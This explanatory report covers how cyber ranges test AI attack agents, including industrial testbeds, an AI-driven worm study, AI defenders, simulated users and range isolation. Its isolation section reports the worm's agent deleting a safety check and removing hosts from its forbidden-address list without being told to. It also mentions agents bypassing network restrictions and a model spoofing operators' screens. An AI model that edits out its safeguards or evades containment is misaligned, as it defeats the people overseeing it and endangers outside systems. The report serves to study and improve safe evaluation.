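Real devices remove the doubts about firmware, but people have to take turns using them. For a 2025 contest, the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) offered attacking teams three physical testbeds, for water treatment, water distribution and electric power. Teams had to book a session, which gave them one hour on the power testbed alone and then three hours on all three, according to SUTD's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025). Testing an AI agent ten times under the same conditions would take ten such sessions, and someone would have to reset the tanks and pumps between them.

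The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on a bench of this kind in Virginia. The bench had real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, on a network divided into zones like a factory's. The operators gave the models the subnet boundaries but no engineering documents. The models met all eight of the firm's objectives, including taking control of the arm and moving it, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

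InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that a person had to approve every exploit and every physical action. This was a sensible way to protect people and an expensive robot, but it affects the result, because an unsupervised model might have broken the equipment, or crashed a controller and lost its access. The test therefore measured the models together with their supervisors. InfoCom also describes the findings as preliminary.

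A compromise called hardware in the loop uses a real controller with simulated machinery. The controller's output signals go to a computer, which calculates how the machinery would respond and sends back matching sensor readings. For a straight-sided water tank, the calculation can be as simple as this:

rate of change of water level = (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area

If 20 litres a second flow into a tank with a floor area of two square metres and none flow out, the level rises by one centimetre a second. The computer has to calculate these changes in real time, because the controller keeps running even if the simulation falls behind.

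This setup preserves the controller's firmware, protocols and timing, and a successful attack causes no real spill. However, it cannot reproduce physical effects that the equations omit. In this example, the equations don't include the tank's rim, so the level can rise forever, and they don't model a pump overheating when it runs dry. A range built on this setup could show that an agent can overfill a tank, but not that the agent can destroy a pump.

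Builders can simulate the controllers as well. *ICSrange* (2019) connected an office network to simulated controllers and water tanks, and ran an attack from the office to the tanks. A range like this is easy to copy and reset, and it can test whether an attacker finds the way from office to plant. It provides little evidence of how a particular manufacturer's controller would react to an unexpected command.

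In July 2026 the US government announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for evaluating language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. It extends an earlier AI testbed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).

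### The worm study's "IoT devices"

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes its worm as spreading across Linux, Windows and IoT devices. The IoT devices in FakeCorp are a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. All four are virtual machines running Alpine Linux, a small general-purpose version of Linux. The hypervisor runs them directly on the server's processor, so they have the same kind of processor as the workstations.

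The worm gained administrator access in 50 of 91 attempts on these four hosts (55%), compared with 256 of 765 (33%) on the other Linux hosts. The builders chose the weaknesses, and success rates on the four hosts ranged from 30% for the camera to 72% for the gateway and the sensor, so the difference does not show that IoT devices are easier targets than servers.

The results do support the narrower conclusion that the worm could probably exploit a real camera with the same flaw as a simulated device, in the same kind of interface. The weaknesses included a default password, an access key built into the software and a missing permission check, all of which occur in real devices. Attacking them mostly involves exchanging messages over the network, which a virtual machine can reproduce well.

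Even after taking over the camera, the worm might fail to copy itself there, because it has to install its own code and supporting software on each new host. The researchers report that the agent kept making errors installing this software on minimal systems, so they gave it purpose-built installation tools. With those, it started a copy on 88% of all the hosts it had taken over. The hosts could also download software packages from a local store that imitated the Internet.

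A real camera may have storage the worm cannot write to, no way to install packages, and too little memory for the worm's code. Programs compiled for a server would not run on the camera's processor. A copy of the worm on the camera could use a language model running elsewhere, so it would not need a GPU, but its own code would still have to run on the camera.

An attacker might get around this by writing a much smaller program for such devices, like Mirai, but the study did not test one. Running real camera firmware in an emulator would show whether the worm's software works on the camera's processor and operating system. Testing a few real cameras would also show whether they have enough memory to run it. The simulated sensor controls no machinery, so taking it over shows nothing about physical damage.

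### Cooling Tower

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack, which Slashdot describes as an attempt to disrupt the control software of a power plant. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. According to AISI, the most recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably. They averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best run completed three.

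The next two leading models also failed. Claude Mythos Preview got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, and AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed on the IT steps too, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Because neither model reached the control system, the tests provide no evidence about how either would attack it.

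AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. If each had the same chance of success, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. But even one success shows that a model could complete the industrial steps.

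Industrial ranges would be more informative if agents could also start inside the control network. Testers could then score reaching controllers and attacking them separately, and see whether a model had improved at attacking them or only at reaching them. These scores would also be useful to plant owners, whose control networks are often easier to reach than they should be.

### Interlocks and operators

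An agent that solves an industrial range has shown that it can disrupt the simulated control system, but a real plant has other safeguards that can prevent a harmful command from causing physical damage. In this field, "safety" means physical safety, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* defines it. Engineers design for it separately from computer security. A safety interlock, for example, blocks or stops a dangerous operation whatever the main controller commands. Some interlocks are separate computers, while others, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure, have no software to attack.

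In one run on Booz Allen's bench, a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely, and one controller at first rejected a stop command. According to Help Net Security, the models often found another method when something blocked them, so a single obstacle may not be enough to stop them. A mechanical valve would be a much harder test, because a model cannot reconfigure it over the network.

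Plant operators can also intervene by switching to manual control or sending someone to close a valve, if the process gives them time. They can notice a vessel that takes three hours to overheat, but if it takes ten seconds, the interlock has to act alone. In one Booz Allen run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Another model identified a way to send commands to the controllers while making the operators' screens show false information. Operators who trusted those screens would lose much of the time that a slow process gives them.

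An attacker also has to know which commands would do damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes this knowledge as what attackers tend to lack. AI models may supply some of it. The security company Frenos found that three leading models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and plans with such gaps could fail at the first interlock.

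An attack can still do harm when interlocks work. Many interlocks protect machinery by shutting it down, which cuts off the water or electricity, and that may be all the attacker wants. In the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days, though nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. An industrial range should therefore score lost service separately from physical damage. To measure physical damage, it needs simulated machinery that can break and a safety system designed to protect it.

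## Defenders, users and background traffic

On a working company network, employees log in, mistype passwords, open attachments and save files in the wrong folder. Their computers exchange traffic with websites and file servers all day. Security software blocks some suspicious activity and raises alerts about the rest, and larger organisations employ a security team to read the alerts. Most ranges for AI agents contain the computers and little else. Some attacks are easier on these ranges because nobody is watching for them, and attacks that rely on deceiving a user are impossible.

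### Hardening, automatic blocking and active defence

Hardening makes a network more difficult to break into before an attack begins, for example by installing fixes, replacing default passwords and dividing the network into segments. Automatic blocking software reacts to an attack by itself. Endpoint protection, for example, runs on each host, looks for suspicious behaviour, and can stop a program or disconnect the machine. An active defender can also connect several minor alerts, work out what the intruder is after, and change passwords that have probably been stolen.

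A range can have defenders, users or background traffic without having the others. AISI acknowledged in April 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalize models for actions that would trigger alerts. Zero Energy is hardened and runs endpoint protection, but nobody responds to the alerts. FakeCorp has no security software and no defender.

Defences on real networks also vary. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a test attack on a critical infrastructure organisation that relied too heavily on endpoint protection. Its staff found evidence of the testers' early activity but did not act on it promptly, and the testers took over the domain. At another organisation, the security team isolated all three of the machines that CISA's testers compromised first, but the testers still found a way to control the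 domain, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. Some real networks are therefore somewhat like an undefended range, and even a quick response may not stop an attack.

Automatic blocking can make a range harder to reset. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) installed Microsoft's commercial endpoint protection on an eight-host version of GOAD, the practice network with linked Active Directory forests. They attacked the network with an automated penetration tester sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai. In early trials, alerts from previous runs accumulated in Microsoft's cloud service, which then rated the hosts high-risk. In later runs, the service locked accounts, disconnected machines and stopped the attacker's programs so quickly that several runs in a row produced almost no data.

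Restoring the hosts' disks would not have solved this, because the alerts were stored elsewhere. Prinos and Brush now clear the alerts after each experiment but have to release locked accounts by hand. They also cannot see how the service decides what to block, so a change in an attacker's score may come from the service rather than the attacker.

### The same networks with and without AI defenders

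*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an active defender changes the result of an attack. The researchers ran an attacking agent on several networks, then repeated some of the attacks with AI defenders present. Without defenders, the attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100%. The 41% is 67 of 164 flags across eight networks from MHBench, an open-source collection, with one hour for each attack. The 100% figure includes a practice lab with only two machines.

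The researchers added defenders to two of the MHBench networks and to two commercial ranges from the company CYBER RANGES. One commercial range represents a technology company, and the other, which the researchers describe as a military scenario, represents a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, started with little more than an entry point. On the commercial ranges, the defenders had a map of the network, administrator passwords, access to the monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start. They could add firewall rules, change passwords, stop programs and disconnect hosts.

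Some defenders used Claude Opus 4.6 too, and others used alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. The table shows how many flags or hosts the attacker captured.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 hosts, one host defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| MHBench, 6 hosts, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
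| MHBench, 30 hosts, one host defended | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| MHBench, 30 hosts, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Technology company, 13 hosts found | 6 and 11 hosts in two sessions | 6 | 11 |
| Military scenario, about 15 hosts | 3 to 16 hosts in four sessions | 0 | 0 |

According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but that range leaves out the least successful defences. With one defended host, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags. When alias2-mini defended the technology company's network, the attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, as many as in its better undefended session. The 55% appears to come from dividing the six hosts lost when Opus 4.6 defended by the 11 lost in that undefended session.

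Protecting one host did little because the attacker could usually use another with the same weakness. Protecting all 30 hosts on the network worked completely, but the defenders did it by setting the firewalls to refuse connections. This made every server unreachable, which would have stopped a real company's business. The researchers counted flags but did not score whether the servers still worked, so the defenders had no reason to keep them reachable.

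Exercises with human defenders often score whether they keep services running. At the 2026 edition of Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, 16 teams were due to defend a power-generation system with nearly 70 physical industrial devices. Keeping the electricity flowing was part of the task, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. A range for AI defenders could do the same by simulating customers who use each service and deducting points whenever a service fails.

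On the technology company's network, the defender running Opus 4.6 lengthened the attack from about four hours to 12. It changed the passwords for the whole domain but left the factory-set passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker got into those tools, found the new passwords in their logs, and still took over the domain. The fall from 11 hosts to six is weaker evidence that the defender helped, because one of the two undefended sessions also ended with six. (Some workstations had crashed during that session.)

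The defender did better in the military scenario. It noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. With alias2-mini defending, the attacker also took no hosts, but the defender put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The researchers attribute the attacker's failure to strong passwords and existing limits on password guessing. Those measures cannot fully explain it, because the attacker took three hosts in a four-hour session with no defender. The difference between these sessions may be partly luck.

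The researchers generally ran each defended configuration once, so we cannot tell how much luck affected the results. They also acknowledge that the attacker was noisy even though they told it to be stealthy, which probably made the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a careful intruder.

The authors have a commercial interest in the results because most work for Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini, and others work for CYBER RANGES. The paper declares no competing interests. Alias Robotics cites the 0–55% result on a web page that also promotes alias2-mini. But the paper reports the model's failures in detail, including a case in which the model locked itself out of its own machine.

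### Five imitated threat groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) used the same two commercial ranges for a larger study in June. The researchers told the attacking agent to imitate five hacking groups that analysts link to Russia, China and North Korea, mainly to test whether a defender could tell the groups apart. Each imitated group attacked both ranges twice, once against a defender running Opus 4.6 and once against one running alias2-mini, for 20 experiments in total. Five of the earlier paper's nine authors also worked on this one, which likewise declares no competing interests.

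All five groups began their attacks in much the same way, by scanning the network and guessing passwords. The researchers classed all ten attacks on the technology company as successful and all ten on the military scenario as defended or stalemates. They defined success as control of the domain or at least three hosts, but one of the ten successes doesn't meet that definition because the attacker took only two firewalls.

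The researchers conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome. The military network has stronger barriers between its segments, but the networks also differ in their passwords. The technology company's firewalls and monitoring tools had factory-set passwords, and the researchers found that changing such passwords was the most effective defensive step. With only two networks, the study cannot separate the effect of the layout from that of the passwords. A better test would use two copies of one network with the same passwords and remove the barriers from one copy.

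The defender's model also mattered more than the win-or-lose classification shows. On the technology company's network, defenders running Opus 4.6 lost 4.6 hosts on average, and those running alias2-mini lost 9.8. One run per pairing is weak evidence, but the smaller model lost more hosts against all five groups, which is unlikely to be chance. The study had no undefended runs of its own for comparison.

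Noticing an attack early did not help much if the defender responded badly. The fastest detection, after about eight minutes, came in a run where the attacker went on to capture all 12 hosts. The defender never noticed the attacker in four of the 20 runs, according to the study's table of detection times, or in three, according to its text. Some defenders also damaged their own networks, and one left a readable password on the workstations it was protecting.

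Neither study shows how the same defences would fare against the newest models. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 in the same AISI report. Stronger models have appeared since.

### The case for active defenders, and its cost

RAND argued in June 2026 that tests of AI attackers now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Claude Code had solved each of RAND's capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, including some that people had almost never solved with a chatbot's help in 2025. RAND expected that ranges full of passive, vulnerable machines would soon become too easy too. It added that AI may also be helping defenders, an effect that attack-only tests don't measure.

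RAND accepts that such tests are more complicated and expensive, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. In the threat-group study, changing only the defender's model roughly doubled the average number of hosts lost. A company could make its new model look safe by testing it against an excellent security team, or dangerous by using a poor one.

Human defenders, like human attackers, learn from each attempt, which makes a test harder to repeat. AI defenders avoid this problem and are cheap to run. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues spent between $1.31 and $63 an hour to protect a whole MHBench network. But an AI defender behaves differently from run to run, so testers need more runs to get a stable average. They also need to keep a fixed version of the defender to compare this year's attackers with last year's.

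Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in letting both sides improve. As models get better, so does the defender, which keeps the range from becoming too easy. But the score then measures the attacker's skill relative to the defender's. If both improve equally, the score stays the same, even though the attacker has become more dangerous to networks without an AI defender.

### What an undefended range still measures

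Testers can use an undefended range to measure an attacker's ability without a defender's performance affecting the result. AISI did this in May 2026 with two models on the same range, The Last Ones. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Testers would need more than ten attempts per model to be sure which is better.

Such comparisons can also show how quickly abilities spread. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about seven months behind the leading closed models on the range The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On shorter tasks the gap was four to five months. The range result could be a useful warning even without defenders present, but AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it used few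 scenarios.

An attacker that fails on an undefended network will usually fail on the same network with a good defender. Exceptions can occur because defenders make mistakes and their tools give an intruder more to attack. Balassone and colleagues found that the attacker took over the defender's system for managing hosts in eight of the ten attacks on the technology company. Success on an undefended network is also informative, since many small organisations have no security team.

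A range without defenders cannot show how an attacker would do against a defended company, a limit that AISI stated itself, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Two models with identical scores may differ greatly in how much detectable activity they produce. Testers could easily measure some of this by installing monitoring software, setting it not to block anything, and counting the alerts that each model sets off. The count would distinguish stealthy models from easily detected ones, but it would not show how a defender would respond.

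The most informative design is to run the same attacker on the same network with no defender, with automatic blocking alone, and with both automatic blocking and an active defender. The undefended runs measure the attacker's ability, and comparing them with the other runs shows how much each defence reduces the attacker's success.

### Simulating users and their traffic

Builders can create background traffic without simulating people. Some traffic generators replay recordings from real networks, while others assemble data packets to a specification or fill them with random data, according to *Tools for Network Traffic Generation* (2021). One generator can imitate several devices. Recordings look realistic, but they do not react as an employee would, for example by changing a password when asked or complaining when a website stops working.

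User simulators go further by operating real programs on the range's hosts. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) describes one called Droids. Its simplest jobs perform one action, such as opening a web page or copying a file from a server. Other jobs choose actions and waiting times at random, and others run several activities in order or at once. For each user, the builder writes a profile that sets how active they are and how much they use the web and the file server. The behaviour varies, but the builder can reuse the same profiles in every experiment.

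To be realistic, simulated staff also need different jobs and some contact with one another. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes a range with five roles, including engineers, plant operators and employees who become victims of the attack. The simulated staff email one another, and the builders considered what each person would know, when they would act and how long each task would take. *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* (Dey, Costé and colleagues, 2021) uses language models to write conversations and documents meant to seem believable to an intruder who reads them.

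Simulated staff can make mistakes as well. In the *ACTING* (2026) platform, a simulated user's response to a deceptive message depends on whether the builder has set them up as a basic or an advanced computer user. This allows attacks that cannot work on a network without users. In one run of the military scenario, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails, but the range had nobody to open them. Real employees also leave passwords and open sessions on the machines they use, which an intruder can collect. Results from a range without users may therefore understate the abilities of an attacker that is good at exploiting people.

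The success of a phishing attack on simulated users depends heavily on the builder's choices. If the builder decides that one user in ten clicks on a link, the range can show what the attacker does after someone clicks, but not how many real employees would click.

Programs that simulate users also leave traces in the logs and communicate with a central server, which no real employee's computer would do. A detector might learn to recognise these traces instead of the attack, and an agent might use them to work out that it is in a range. According to *PicoDomain* (2020), which describes a recorded network dataset, user emulation is often the most challenging part of a simulation. The PicoDomain researchers used scripts for web browsing and file sharing but logged in and out by hand through the hypervisor. Dey and colleagues controlled each workstation with a program running outside it, which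 should leave fewer traces on the machine.

*PHASE* (2025) cites a survey in which only about 8% of cyber ranges prioritised realistic traffic. It also criticises well-known simulators for assuming, without checking against real data, that their simulated users behave like people. Such a check could compare how often simulated and real employees log in, how long they stay idle and how many files they open.

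### Why harmless activity matters for detection

Background activity has a large effect on detection because attacks are rare. Suppose the staff and computers on a network produce a million harmless events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and an intruder produces ten. A detector raises an alarm for 90% of the intruder's events and for only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise nine true alarms and 1,000 false ones:

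share of alarms that are true = 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the security team has 84 hours of work a day, enough for more than ten people on eight-hour shifts. Cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would still leave about 11 false alarms for every true one.

If the same detector faced the same attack in a range without users, where the computers' routine activity produces 1,000 harmless events a day, it would raise nine true alarms and one false one. 90% of its alarms would then be true, and a defender could investigate all of them and easily catch the intruder.

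Real security teams can face worse odds than those in the example. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security centres that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01%, or roughly two to 13 a day, related to true attacks.

False alarms are also one reason companies limit automatic blocking. If the detector in the example blocked events instead of raising alarms, it would interrupt harmless work 1,000 times a day. Microsoft advises customers to run each new rule for 30 days without blocking anything, so they can see what it would have stopped and add exceptions. A range without users has no work to interrupt, so its builders can switch on the strictest rules at once, and its endpoint protection may be stricter than in most companies.

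Background traffic would do less to hide a loud attacker than a quiet one. In the military scenario, the monitoring tools recorded 4,157 alerts in the 32 minutes before the Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attack, and a burst that large might well stand out on a busy network too. An intruder who tries one stolen password an hour would be much harder to find among thousands of employees logging in, so a range needs realistic users most when it tests whether a defender can catch a quiet attacker.

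## Keeping the range isolated

The more closely a range resembles a working network, the more its hosts need the Internet, because employees open websites, computers download updates, and intruders fetch tools from servers they control. But any outbound access (a path for traffic to leave the range) could also carry an attack to somebody else's computer. Isolation means nothing inside the range can act on systems outside it, and builders achieve this to very different degrees.

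### From air gaps to live connections

The strictest arrangement is an air gap, in which the range has no physical or wireless connection to any outside network. Antivirus researchers traditionally worked this way. *A Plan for Malware Containment in the DETER Testbed* (Ostrenga, Schwab and Braden, 2007) reports that most organisations kept infected machines in a secured room with no outside connection, and that no disk that entered the room could leave it.

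An air gap is inconvenient because staff have to work on site and carry in all the software. It is especially awkward for testing AI, since developers usually run closed models in their own data centres, which an air-gapped range can't reach. Testers can download a copy of an open-weight model in advance, but they need the developer's cooperation to get a copy of a closed one.

A virtual network with no route out is cheaper. The hypervisor passes traffic between the virtual machines and forwards nothing beyond them. The server underneath may still have an internet connection, so the isolation holds only if the hypervisor has no exploitable flaw and its operators have set it up correctly.

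A filtered network lets hosts send some requests, which a server in the laboratory answers with stored copies of web pages and software packages. An agent can install common tools as if it were online, but it gets an error if it requests something the builders did not store.

Other ranges have a real internet connection, which the builders restrict, log and watch. Agents can look up information and download whatever they need, but they can also reach real people's systems. Safety then depends on the builders setting the right restrictions and on someone quickly noticing any mistakes in them.

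### What "isolated" can mean

Builders use the word "isolated" for all of these arrangements. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* calls its test environments isolated, but says they are meant to limit a model's access to external systems, which may leave some access in place. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also describes the virtual machines that agents used in the institute's July 2026 tests as isolated, yet AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying this was standard in its cyber testing. "Isolated" here could only mean separated from the computer running the tests.

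DETER changed in a similar way. Its founding statement called for a testbed fully isolated from the Internet, but by 2007 researchers were operating it remotely. Ostrenga and colleagues describe it as accessible from the Internet, though the experimental machines had no direct path back out. Operators still had to disconnect the whole testbed for experiments with real malware.

According to the website for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the experiment ran in an isolated virtual network, and the environment prevented digital interference in either direction. The paper describes a filtered network rather than an air-gapped one. FakeCorp's hosts could send web requests, which a server answered with saved content. They could also contact five support services on the hypervisor's server, including a clock and the link to the language model.

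The researchers observed no breach, so the website's description may be accurate about the outcome. But FakeCorp's isolation depended on software rules working continuously for seven days on 15 copies of the network, whereas an air gap stays in place until someone plugs in a cable.

Most ranges for language-model agents need at least one path across the boundary, because the model usually runs outside the range. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* recommends blocking all outbound traffic except to destinations the test requires, such as the model's own service. If the harness also runs outside the range and sends commands in, the hosts inside don't need a path to the model. A worm makes isolation harder, because every copy carries its own harness and has to query a model from inside the network.

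Readers therefore learn little from the label about how isolated a range is. A better description lists every system that a host can contact during a run and explains what stops the host from contacting others.

### Enforcement out of the agent's reach

An agent that gains administrator access to a machine can stop any program on it, change its firewall and edit its files, so it can switch off any safeguard installed there. The worm's developers concluded that isolation has to be enforced from a part of the system where the agent has no privileges. In FakeCorp, this was the operating system of the server that ran the virtual machines.

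Their own runs provided evidence for this. As an extra precaution, they had put a list of forbidden addresses in the worm's code. The agent sometimes removed a host from the list because it planned to attack that host, and the controls outside the virtual machines stopped the attempt. At other times, a faulty safety check prevented a new copy of the worm from starting, and the agent deleted the check. Nobody had told it to edit the list or delete the check. The agent may not have been trying to escape, since it was treating the safeguards like any other obstacle to its task.

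The same principle favors virtual machines over containers. Containers on a host share its kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw can reach everything else running there. The processor keeps the memory of virtual machines separate, so an agent with full control of one would still need to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware to get out.

Researchers used this design long before AI agents. In *GQ*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe a system for running captured malware in which a separate server controlled what each infected machine could send. They assumed that the malware could do anything to its own machine but could not escape the virtual environment. DETER applied the same rule to its human users. Experiments that needed the Internet went through a machine with a firewall, and DETERLab's *Risky Experiment Support* says that users had no administrator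 rights on it.

Telling an agent to stay inside the range is an even weaker safeguard than a program on a captured host, because it relies on the model under test to obey. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026. The guidance warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Testers often turn off those built-in safeguards anyway, to find out everything the model can do.

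### The worm study's four layers

FakeCorp had four layers of isolation, each meant to catch a different fault. In an earlier notice, published in July, ASD (2026) recommends overlapping layers for AI agents in general.

The first layer was a set of default-deny traffic rules, which rejected everything the builders had not expressly allowed. The rules guarded against the worm attacking a machine outside its own copy of the network, whether on the Internet or in one of the 14 other copies. Default-deny rules are safer than a list of forbidden destinations because a forgotten entry usually breaks something inside the range instead of leaving a way out.

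The rules made an exception for web traffic, because the worm needed software packages to install itself on new hosts. The second layer was a proxy, a server that handles web requests for other machines. It returned only content that the researchers had stored beforehand, which kept requests for software from reaching real websites. It also made the range more realistic, since the hosts appeared to be online.

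Support services can also open connections out of the range. For example, a proxy may try to update an old page, and a service that looks up internet addresses may forward requests it cannot resolve to an outside server. The third layer therefore blocked outbound connections from the laboratory's servers as well as from the hosts. The researchers also stopped the proxy from updating its stored pages.

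The fourth layer guarded against human error. Before starting, the worm had to get permission from a service inside the laboratory, so it would shut down if a researcher launched it on an ordinary laptop by mistake. The service also refused permission if a monitoring program found that any isolation rule had changed. The researchers say this check only guards against accidents, because anyone with the code could remove it.

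The paper calls the four layers independent, which is a fair description of how they handle many simple mistakes, but only up to a point. The researchers acknowledge that no single layer was enough for web traffic, and that an operator could open another path by accidentally deleting the rule that directed web traffic to the proxy. A second monitoring program restored that rule automatically if it disappeared.

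The traffic rules, the launch check and the outbound block on the hypervisor's server all ran on that server, so an attacker who took it over could disable all three. Unplugging the server from outside networks would have added a layer of isolation that no software on it could remove.

The researchers list several other weaknesses:

- The program that imitated hardware for the virtual machines was larger than the stripped-down versions that cloud companies use, which gives an attacker more code to search for flaws. The smaller programs could not run everything the experiment needed, including Windows.
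- Connecting a GPU directly to a virtual machine weakens the barrier between that machine and the server's memory. Cloud companies avoid doing this for customers they do not trust. The weakness mattered mostly in the separate test with real GPUs.
- After the experiments, a review found that one rule could have let a captured host send one-way messages to a few support services. The host could not have received replies, so it could not have opened an ordinary connection.

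The last weakness was minor, but the researchers found it only after the worm had run. They recommend that independent experts review the isolation of such experiments separately from the science, with minimum requirements for network isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown. A review would be most useful before the first run.

The researchers defend the design by arguing that the worm would have needed new flaws in well-maintained software to escape, and that it had shown skill at attacking applications and operating systems but not hypervisors. This is reasonable for a worm whose model fits on one GPU, but testers cannot assume that a leading model is unable to discover new flaws if that is what they are testing. After OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions in 2026, security experts said that the most capable models may need air-gapped tests, Alspach reports in *Frontier AI Testing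 Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*.

### What isolation costs an experiment

Stricter isolation makes some experiments impossible. Kreibich and colleagues spent six years running malware in GQ, much of it from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers that take orders from a remote operator. A fully isolated bot does almost nothing because it cannot receive orders, but with free access to the Internet it sends spam and attacks people.

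Worms had been easier to study than bots because when a worm tried to spread, the researchers could redirect its connections to more machines in the laboratory and watch it infect them. In early 2006, GQ caught 66 worms from 14 families. Bots needed contact with machines outside the laboratory, so the team developed a procedure for allowing as little contact as possible.

The researchers began by blocking everything and sending the malware's traffic to a server that accepted it without giving a meaningful answer. They studied what the malware was trying to do, identified which messages were requests for commands, and allowed only those. Then they ran it again and adjusted the rules. Allowing all web traffic would have been too permissive, because malware can use the web to attack websites as well as to fetch commands.

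Even a small exception to the isolation could cause problems. In 2009 the team was studying bots that stopped sending spam if the mail server's greeting looked wrong. The team let a single test message through to Gmail, and its machines were soon on a blocklist of suspected spammers. The bots had introduced themselves to mail servers with an unusual word, which Google recognised and reported. The team stopped allowing such messages and had its own mail server copy the greetings of real ones.

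Strict rules also caught unexpected behaviour. In 2008 the researchers were running bots that relayed messages for the Storm botnet, and articles at the time often said these bots did not attack anyone themselves. GQ then intercepted attempts to use them to log in to other people's websites and insert malicious code. Rules based on the published descriptions would have let the attacks through.

Kreibich and colleagues were confident that tight rules could prevent harm as long as they could distinguish commands sent to the malware from its attacks, though the malware might not always work under those rules. AI agents make this distinction harder. An agent may write different requests in every run, so rules that fit its traffic in one run may be wrong in the next. It could also use the same website to read documentation, download a tool or launch an attack.

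DETER's operators tried to match the isolation to the danger of the malware. Ostrenga and colleagues proposed four classes, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Class 1 malware never changes, and antivirus software recognises it. Class 2 changes form but remains recognisable. Class 3 includes malware that scanners cannot always recognise and malware that infects a machine's permanent memory outside the disk. Class 4 is unknown malware. Under the plan, researchers could run the first two classes remotely, some Class 3 malware would be decided case by case, and Class 4 required complete isolation.

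A worm directed by a language model belongs in one of the two higher classes. FakeCorp's researchers had written the worm's starting code, but they could not know what attack code it would produce for each host, and a scanner might not recognise that code. Under DETER's plan, the worm would have needed either complete isolation or special permission.

Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues, who also worked on DETER, argued in 2008 that complete isolation was a poor general solution. It makes an experiment hard to set up, observe and control, and unexpected paths or equipment failures can still break it. They proposed combining limits on the testbed with limits on the experiment itself. If researchers know an experiment will behave in certain ways, the testbed can safely allow it more contact with the outside.

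Their example is a worm that shuts down unless it receives a signal every 30 seconds. The testbed sends the signal and keeps the signal from leaving, so any copy of the worm that escapes soon stops. A fast worm could still spread widely in 30 seconds, so the researchers also limit the worm to one message after each signal. It can then spread by at most one generation outside the testbed. The message limit would work for a study of how the worm chooses its targets but would ruin a study of how fast it spreads.

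The scheme depends on the worm following its own code. An AI agent might delete the part that waits for the signal, as FakeCorp's agent deleted other safety checks. Wroclawski and colleagues also considered limits enforced from outside the experiment, which suit AI agents better. For example, disconnecting FakeCorp's shared GPUs would have stopped every copy of the worm in the main runs from planning another step, although programs the copies had already started could have kept running. This would not stop a worm that had installed its own model.

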